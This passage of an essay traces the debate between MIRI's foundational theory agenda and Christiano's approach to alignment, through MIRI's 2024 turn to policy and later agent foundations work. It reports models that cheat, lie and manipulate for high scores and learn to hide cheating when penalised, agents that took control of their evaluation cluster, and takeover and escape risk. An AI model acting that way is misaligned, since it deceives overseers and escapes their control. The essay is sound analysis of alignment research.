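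Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had prompted the piece, was most sceptical of the opening premise. He thought the first decisive systems might reason about consequences only within certain domains, as AlphaGo reasons about moves but not about the physical world. He was also unsure whether training would leave a system's goals arbitrary, since selection might favour reasonable ones.

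Soares also corrected Taylor's suggestion that MIRI believed in a small core of good reasoning that would be important for making AI capable. He thought that good reasoning had a compact description, but he expected that people could build a highly capable system without knowing it, and said he would be less worried "by a decent margin" if they couldn't. MIRI's pessimism rests partly on this expectation. If builders had to understand reasoning to reproduce it, anyone who built an AGI would have the understanding that safety requires.

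Taylor listed four responses to the argument. People could use limited AI as a tool and do the consequentialist reasoning themselves. They could hope that algorithms they understand will keep doing most of the reasoning, as she thought they did in AlphaGo. They could look for the core of good reasoning and try to have AI built on it, which was the aim of MIRI's HRAD work. Or they could learn to align a system whose reasoning is messy, which was Christiano's aim. She added that MIRI's choice of topics, such as decision theory, rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for.

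Her other piece is about "messy" AI, meaning AI found by gradient descent or brute-force search rather than built on principles like those of probability theory. She collected eighteen intuitions behind the two research programmes and took four of them to be common ground: a very intelligent agent can have silly goals, it will by default seek resources and deceive its operators, most simple goals are maximized by bizarre outcomes, and patches don't fix the underlying problem. These are largely the difficulties in Yudkowsky's talk, so Christiano's greater hope did not come from denying them.

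MIRI and Christiano disagreed about what to do next. MIRI's researchers thought that confusion about something like planning usually goes away once someone finds the algorithm behind it. For example, anyone who understands ideal chess play can explain the moves of a program that approximates it. MIRI found it hard to imagine another kind of explanation that would justify calling an AI aligned. Christiano thought that technical problems usually turn out to be either solvable or impossible for a reason that one can state. So he looked for a general recipe that would turn any method of building AI into an equally powerful method of building aligned AI. He expected a failure to be nearly as useful as a success, because a clear obstruction would show people which methods were dangerous and help persuade them to coordinate.

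The difficulty of alignment then depends partly on how much extra work it takes. Christiano asked whether aligned systems would take 1000%, 10%, or 0.1% more work than unaligned ones, and thought the answer was far from obvious. On a ten-year project with a fixed staff, 1000% would add a hundred years and 0.1% about four days. Coral's minimum for robust software would add two years. Christiano guessed that the extra work would grow more slowly than the project, but he had already found a case that might make his most ambitious aim unachievable. The case was a program that models how people judge translations and then searches for the translation they would rate highest.

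Wei Dai was more pessimistic than either side. He doubted that people could work out what they ultimately value without a lot of support, and he expected aligned AI to take more resources to design, maintain and secure than AI with a simple goal. Soares answered that the first superhuman AI should do only the minimum needed to stabilise the situation and buy time to think about the rest, rather than carry out humanity's considered wishes. That is a much smaller problem. *Why AI Safety?* makes the same distinction, between a weak version of alignment for systems just capable enough to prevent accidents and misuse, and a full version that can wait. MIRI's bleakest descriptions of the difficulty therefore need careful reading, because MIRI thought that even the strawberry task was out of reach.

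Taylor found all eighteen intuitions at least somewhat compelling and concluded that the programmes might fit together. MIRI's kind of theory could explain how simple rules of reasoning carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check, and Christiano's methods could then train a competitive system to use those rules. But AI Impacts, which later interviewed Christiano, reported that many of his disagreements with MIRI were still messy and imprecise.

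### Does intelligence have a compact theory?

MIRI's programme rests on an assumption that Richard Ngo named in his September 2018 LessWrong essay *Realism about rationality*. Realists, in his sense, believe that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general. They expect intelligence to resemble momentum, which has an exact definition that applies to any object and that physicists can build on indefinitely. Ngo thought it was more like evolutionary fitness, which is a useful idea but depends on nearly every detail of an organism's body and surroundings, so no short formula can give its value.

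He didn't count AIXI as evidence for realism. It defines intelligent behaviour by brute force and explains little about real minds, just as particle physics explains little about biology.

Logical induction is some of the best evidence on the realist side, because its two basic requirements turned out to imply many others, as one would expect in a subject with real laws. On the other side, Christiano expected the details of good reasoning to be as messy as biology. Researchers have often tried to formalise how people think, and Taylor noted that this hasn't always led to the most capable systems. Deep learning, which learns its rules from data, has often done better.

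These findings are compatible, because an ideal reasoner can have a compact theory while the machines that people build remain as complicated as organisms. Chess programs, for example, stayed intricate after Shannon had defined perfect play. Besides realism about the ideal, MIRI also needed either for the ideal to reveal something about the safety of messy systems or for builders to abandon such systems.

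### From great difficulty to theory first

Even if MIRI is right that ordinary AI development is likely to end in catastrophe, the case for beginning with foundational theory depends on further premises: that testing, training and oversight can't provide enough confidence, that a theory of the right kind exists, that it will apply to the systems people build, and that theorists can finish it before somebody builds them.

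Some invented numbers show how much depends on the last three. Let the chance of a good outcome be 5% by default. Let better oversight raise it to 15% for certain, and let a theory raise it to 50%, but only if it exists, applies and arrives in time. Theory is the better bet only if the chance of all that exceeds

(0.15 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) ≈ 22%

Someone who puts this chance at 10% should work on oversight, and someone who puts it at 30% should work on theory, although both agree there is a 95% chance that things go wrong if nobody acts.

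Another premise concerns alternatives outside technical research. When a reader asked Soares in 2015 which part of reducing existential risk was most neglected, he named policy and international coordination. Dai, who thought alignment was harder than MIRI did, concluded that people should also pursue approaches to AI risk that don't depend on solving it. The case for such approaches grows stronger as the technical problem looks more hopeless.

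Finally, one has to believe that others won't do the work. Soares acknowledged this in MIRI's question session of October 2016, when he said he would think MIRI less important if universities and companies turned out to be routinely filling the gaps in research.

### From an inapplicable theory to an easier problem

Dewey gave HRAD's descriptions only a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI. Someone who accepted that estimate and also believed, with MIRI, that only such a theory could justify confidence would have to put the chance of ever having that confidence at 25% or less. Dewey's estimate therefore doesn't show that MIRI's fears were exaggerated.

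MIRI's side had reached the more pessimistic conclusion by October 2013. In Open Philanthropy's record of a strategy discussion that month, one speaker expected the easiest and fastest route to AGI to be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower algorithms, very different from anything people would design with safety in mind. This was then an argument for MIRI's work, but four years later nearly the same prediction about what advanced AI would look like was Dewey's main reason to doubt that the work would be useful.

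The theory's failure doesn't show that alignment is easier unless something else can provide the confidence, or alignment is less likely to fail by default. Dewey accepted the first condition, since he hoped AI systems could learn to reason from humans. If that approach fails, his doubts about HRAD are another reason to think alignment is hard.

Ngo's position has the same structure. In a later debate with Yudkowsky, which MIRI published, he agreed that it seems very difficult for people to align arbitrarily capable AIs. One reason he gave for being more optimistic was that AIs will at some point be doing most of the work. That reason depends on whether people can trust AIs with alignment research, not on his doubts about a compact theory of intelligence. Soares and Fallenstein had chosen their problems in 2014 on the assumption that people can't trust AIs to solve some of them.

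## How have the two sides' expectations fared since 2018?

MIRI was the first to assess the research it had described in 2018, reporting at the end of 2019 "steady progress" on the private work but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the attempt to find practical foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main focus.

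Soares did not know whether the work failed because MIRI made mistakes in carrying it out, because the subject was difficult, or because the theory was flawed. If MIRI did the work badly, another team could succeed with the same idea, but if the theory was wrong, nobody should repeat it. Outsiders can't tell which it was, because MIRI kept the work private and no outside reviewer assessed it.

MIRI stopped the projects partly because they were moving slowly. It thought AGI might be near, so slow research wasn't worth continuing even if the theory behind it was sound. Some staff, including Soares, still had some hope in that theory. A few tried to rescue the projects, while others left. MIRI also remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the alignment proposals it had seen from others.

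The notices at the top of MIRI's research guide show the same change. The guide, Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, dates from around 2015 and lists the mathematics students should learn for each topic in HRAD. In a March 2019 notice, MIRI said that the guide was out of date and that programmers could apply for engineering jobs without knowing any of its research. By June 2022 MIRI was hiring less and had stopped its workshops for programmers. It suggested that people with questions write to Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, or post on LessWrong.

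### From research to policy

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced a change of strategy. MIRI now thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Public communication would support that aim, and research would probably have a lower priority than policy or communication.

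Bourgon gave two reasons. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because some of its staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. MIRI did not think policy was likely to work, but thought it more likely to work than any other plan it knew of. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the goal as a halt "for a very long time".

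MIRI kept its standard of assurance through this change. It wanted the halt to last until humanity's "justified confidence about its understanding of relevant phenomena" had drastically changed, which is close to the wording Soares and Fallenstein used in 2014. They had wanted theorists to reach that understanding before anyone built the AI, whereas ten years later MIRI wanted governments to stop AI development until someone did.

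The decision had critics inside and outside MIRI. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term and that MIRI should produce technical work for regulators and for decision makers at AI companies. Soares and Yudkowsky went further than the official strategy in turning away from research. Both believed that people should not attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence and should first find ways to make people smarter.

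One reader of the announcement thought MIRI had given up too early. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions, and argued that their failure was weak evidence. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein dropped the assumption.

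Some invented numbers show how far this argument goes. If each original attempt has a 5% chance of success, independently of the rest, the chance that 15 in a row fail is

0.95^15 ≈ 46%

so 15 failures would be unsurprising. If each had a 20% chance, the figure would be about 4%. And if the attempts shared assumptions, there were fewer than 15 independent ones. The reader is right that the record doesn't show the problem to be unsolvable. But MIRI's claim was about time. A method that succeeds once in twenty attempts is of little use to someone who expects to have nine years and knows of a dozen people able to make an attempt.

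### Where the theorists went

MIRI continued its work on agent foundations throughout the private programme. In 2020 it named two results as its most interesting public work, and both address problems from the 2014 agenda.

Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" drop the assumption that the boundary between an agent and its environment is fixed, so one can divide the same situation in several ways. A frame lists the options of whatever one chooses to call the agent, the options of everything else, and the world that results from each pair of options. Two people carrying a sofa upstairs, for example, can count as one agent facing a staircase or as two agents, each part of the other's environment.

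Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed "infra-Bayesianism" for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true world, the situation in which Solomonoff's learner failed. A hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, and the agent chooses the action with the best guaranteed result. Suppose the agent believes that every even-numbered bit it receives will be 0, and has no opinion about the odd ones. It can choose between a bet that pays $3 if the next even bit is 0 and one that pays $10 if the next odd bit is 1. The first guarantees $3 and the second guarantees nothing, so the agent takes the first. The guarantee holds as long as the belief about the even bits is true, even if whatever produces the odd bits is too complicated for the agent to model or contains the agent itself.

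MIRI (2024) announced in June that its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would give significant results in time. Senior staff had considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both. MIRI did not say that any of the team's results were wrong, and called its work "stellar".

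Abram Demski described the same event more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), writing that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He said he would keep working on the tiling problem, the question of when one intelligence can trust another. He wanted to know when AI systems will choose to preserve their own safety properties and when people can justifiably trust them.

Demski also thought that a lack of the feedback public research gets significantly slowed secret research, "contrary to some views at MIRI". He said people at MIRI had assumed that something would happen if they found a good enough result, but it was never clear to him what. Soares had defended privacy in 2018 partly on the grounds that researchers think more freely when they don't expect to publish. Demski is only one witness, though he worked at MIRI for years and had no evident reason to prefer one answer.

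Research on agent foundations continued after the team ended. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a conference of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in a series, with logical induction and decision theory among its topics. An announcement on Dellago's LessWrong page introduced AIXI Labs, a new organisation that plans to use Hutter's theory to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence is dangerous, and to build prototypes of remedies. In an *Understanding Trust project update*, Demski put most of his hope for 2026 in condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts. He hoped it would soon allow a formal definition of ideas such as agency and alignment that still holds when an agent changes how it describes the world. The diamond problem had required something similar in 2015.

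The largest new home is Resolution, a non-profit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that its founders came from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a start-up working on alignment theory. Its agent foundations team consists of Demski, Garrabrant, Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and Jeremy Gillen. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen says they will continue in the spirit of MIRI's team. He thinks their work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally more important. MIRI's position is roughly the same, except that Gillen's team thinks the research is still worth doing.

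Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is paying for this. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and the need for computing power. The total is about eleven times what the same funder gave MIRI in five grants from 2016 to 2020. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation. Agent foundations is one item in Resolution's long list of research areas, so the grant is not a late endorsement of HRAD, but it does show that the funder now sees a case for funding a large amount of alignment theory.

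### Machine learning came first

Dewey expected that if advanced AI arrived soon, it would resemble the machine learning of 2017. The most capable systems of 2026 are neural networks trained first to predict enormous amounts of human text and then on feedback and tasks. They aren't theorem provers, and no one designed them to approximate AIXI.

This supports Dewey's view but is only weak evidence against MIRI's, since MIRI had expected much the same. MIRI had hoped builders would choose designs that were easier to understand, but they did not.

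The arrival of neural networks does weaken the case for HRAD on Dewey's own terms, because much of his 25% credence that the theory would apply came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different. He never gave the breakdown, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose he gave that possibility 40%, and that it supplied 15 of the 25 percentage points. The other 10 came from the 60% chance that advanced AI would look like machine learning, so once he learns that it does, the credence becomes

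0.10 / 0.60 ≈ 17%

That is lower but far from zero.

He had also looked for a case in which a complete formal description of ideal reasoning helped somebody predict, explain or fix a fault in a real system. He found none in 2017, and none is evident nine years later. Resolution's founders wrote in 2026 that several non-profits work on the theory of alignment, but that none had yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the most advanced systems. As founders of a new organisation, they had a motive to say that existing ones fall short, but they also believe in theory and went on to hire former MIRI researchers, so they had little reason to understate theory's influence. They expect that future work can combine some deep ideas from agent foundations with existing language models.

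MIRI's ideas have had more influence than its theorems. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking only for themselves said that many of the agent foundations team's ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. The clearest example is subsystem alignment, the worry that training a network may produce something that pursues its own goal. Evan Hubinger worked on this at MIRI in 2020, under the name "inner alignment", and later became an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Gillen counts *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper that introduced the term, among the achievements of the MIRI tradition.

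Soares had called this sort of result deconfusion. The result made a fear precise enough for others to study in real networks. Under Rice and Manheim's distinction, though, it is a useful concept and not a precise theory, since nobody can derive a safe training method from it. The idea that spread was not among the theorems about logic and probability that the 2016 reviewers had judged.

### Human feedback as assurance

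Dewey's preferred alternative, learning to reason from humans, had more early success than he could have expected. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers and the system learns to give answers they prefer. It was a key technique behind ChatGPT and is still one of the main ways developers shape a model's behaviour.

Training AI on text also helped. As late as 2019, well-known researchers debated whether AI could ever learn human values, because the leading systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Transformer's article *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that a model trained to predict what people write also learns a great deal about what they value. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher, says such models understand human values "fairly innately".

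A modern language model can explain at length what is wrong with curing cancer by kidnapping test subjects. This partly confirms Christiano's 2017 argument that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to know that they don't want to die. It also removes part of the value specification problem.

In 2017 Christiano and Soares were both more worried about a mistake in the underlying framework than about a poor model of what people want. Nine years later, Christiano's own account of the evidence is mostly about the first problem. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which introduces three lectures he gave in November 2026, he says that current methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He says that when developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns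 to cheat more cleverly. He thinks none of the available remedies is reliable yet.

An example with invented figures shows why penalties can mislead developers. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its tasks and its developers can detect nine cheats in ten. They penalise every cheat they detect until they detect none. If the model stopped all the cheating they could detect, it would still cheat on 1% of tasks. If it learned to hide a third of that cheating and stopped the rest, it would cheat on 4%, and the developers would measure zero in both cases.

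Yudkowsky's 2016 example of the AI that wants people to smile has the same structure. The example now seems to apply to systems that learn from approval as well as to those whose goals a programmer wrote by hand, at least with current training methods.

Dewey's proposal is still defensible, because developers did not quite carry it out. He wanted people to train a machine's reasoning rather than its results, so models that cheat for a high score are evidence against the method he was criticising. His version may be harder to build or less competitive, or it may fail in a different way. Dai warned in 2017 that Christiano's approach looked promising partly because few people had examined it, and that warning has held up well.

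Christiano, whose writing inspired Dewey's alternative to theory, no longer treats human feedback as a route to assurance for much more powerful systems. He told reporters in October 2026 that it is "extremely difficult to scale" and will probably break down at some point, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. He now leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory organisation that is developing a backup in case today's methods fail completely, and he puts its chance of success nearer 10% than 50%. In 2017 he gave his overall approach about even odds, but the two figures concern different research programmes, so the difference between them doesn't measure a loss of confidence.

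People inside the companies don't claim to have this assurance either. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* reports two statements from September 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he believed no laboratory had sufficiently solved alignment and monitoring. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so.

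### Failures that people could see

Dewey had also predicted that if a lack of theory exposed people to many unforeseen problems, some would show up early, in systems too weak to do great harm. He turned out to be right. Besides the cheating, there was a break-in in the summer of 2026 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Christiano and Wiblin describe it, AI agents that OpenAI was testing ended up in control of the computer cluster that ran their evaluation. Christiano said this and similar events had done very little harm.

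Researchers also deliberately create misaligned behaviour in real models under controlled conditions and test which remedies work. They call this "model organisms" research, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

Some researchers conclude that alignment is easier than people had feared. Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that people can fail many times and still recover, because progress has been smooth and no single new model gives its owner a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. This is the gradual learning Karnofsky asked for in 2012, and circumstances have favoured it more than Yudkowsky expected.

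Christiano draws a more pessimistic lesson from the same events. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, and that the main things missing were agents that saw people as obstacles and an ambition to take full control. If people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly even.

In 2017 Soares thought a careful team was more likely to get stuck on a misalignment it could see than to miss a fatal flaw. That forecast has held up surprisingly well. By late 2026 developers can see the misbehaviour but, according to Christiano, have no dependable remedy.

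Dewey also suggested that early failures would show researchers whether they needed HRAD's kind of understanding. So far, the failures have led them to seek a better understanding of trained networks, and seldom a theory of ideal agents. An account of Newcomb's problem would not have helped OpenAI contain its agents, though theories about which behavior training rewards, or what a network has learned, might have.

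### The return of guarantees

Formal guarantees have returned as a goal, mostly through people outside MIRI. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

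Suppose the AI schedules power stations. The world model would describe the grid and the range of likely demand. The specification might be that no power line carries more than its rated load. The AI could be an opaque neural network, because the verifier would check the schedule, or the controller that produces it, and reject anything it couldn't certify. The certificate might be probabilistic, showing for example that the chance of an overload is below one in a million.

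Early on, Yudkowsky wanted a proof about an AI's reasoning, showing that its goals would survive as it rewrote itself. Guaranteed safe AI instead limits what the machine can do in a domain that people have modelled. It needs no theory of the machine's goals and no trust between one version and the next. This avoids the Löbian obstacle but leaves open how to handle an AI that isn't confined to such a domain.

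The world model is the weakest point. Suppose the certificate puts the risk at one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important. In that case the certificate provides no protection, so the total risk could be as high as

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1%

A better proof would hardly change this figure. Rowhammer exploits an omission of this kind. Karnofsky's 2012 objection also applies, because somebody still has to write the specification, which is feasible for a power line but much harder for "do no harm" in a conversation or a company. A system that may act only where people have built a verified model will also be less useful than a rival that may act anywhere.

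Dalrymple, a leading advocate of guarantees who works at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has become less worried about AI without them. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment.

Resolution has adopted a looser version of the goal. Its founders say that people would ideally have a proof of safety before building a superintelligence, but will probably have to settle for something "well short" of that. The founders want reasons to believe that good behaviour in tests will continue in situations that nobody can control. This is nearly the standard of the 2014 agenda, but they mean to apply it to deep learning.

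One kind of reason they seek is an "asymptotic guarantee", a theorem that a way of training AI leads to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour if certain quantities, such as training time and data, are large enough. One such way of training is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can decide between them. Asymptotic guarantees exist for some simple learning algorithms. Resolution says that none exist for neural networks or any other learner that might plausibly reach AGI, and it doesn't aim to prove them for neural networks. It plans to prove theorems under assumptions about training and then bring practice as close to those assumptions as it can.

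The weakness of logical induction's guarantees could reappear here. Suppose one method's failure rate after *n* steps of training is 1/√*n* and another's is 1/log₁₀ *n*. Both fall towards zero, but after a trillion steps the first is one in a million and the second is still about 8%. A theorem that guarantees only eventual safety would cover both methods, so developers also need to know how quickly the failure rate falls. Resolution's founders accept that their proofs will be about simplified cases and that an experiment could add confidence even after a formal proof. Soares and Fallenstein would have agreed about experiments, but they had hoped for a theory that applied to the machine itself.

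### Systems that nobody has built yet

All this evidence comes from systems that people can still switch off, while MIRI's warning was mainly about systems that they can't. Garriga-Alonso and Yudkowsky would both expect years of manageable failures before systems reach that point. They disagree about whether the same methods will keep working after it. The history of chess from 1836 to 1997, which Soares liked to appeal to, includes no program that had a reason to deceive its programmers about how well it played.

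Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, told Reed (2026) in June that he expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, a good record with weaker models is less evidence about stronger ones than it seems, though it is strong evidence if Leike is right that safeguards can keep improving with the models. Christiano thinks there is a real chance that within six to eighteen months there will be AI systems that would be very hard to defeat if they tried to escape human control.
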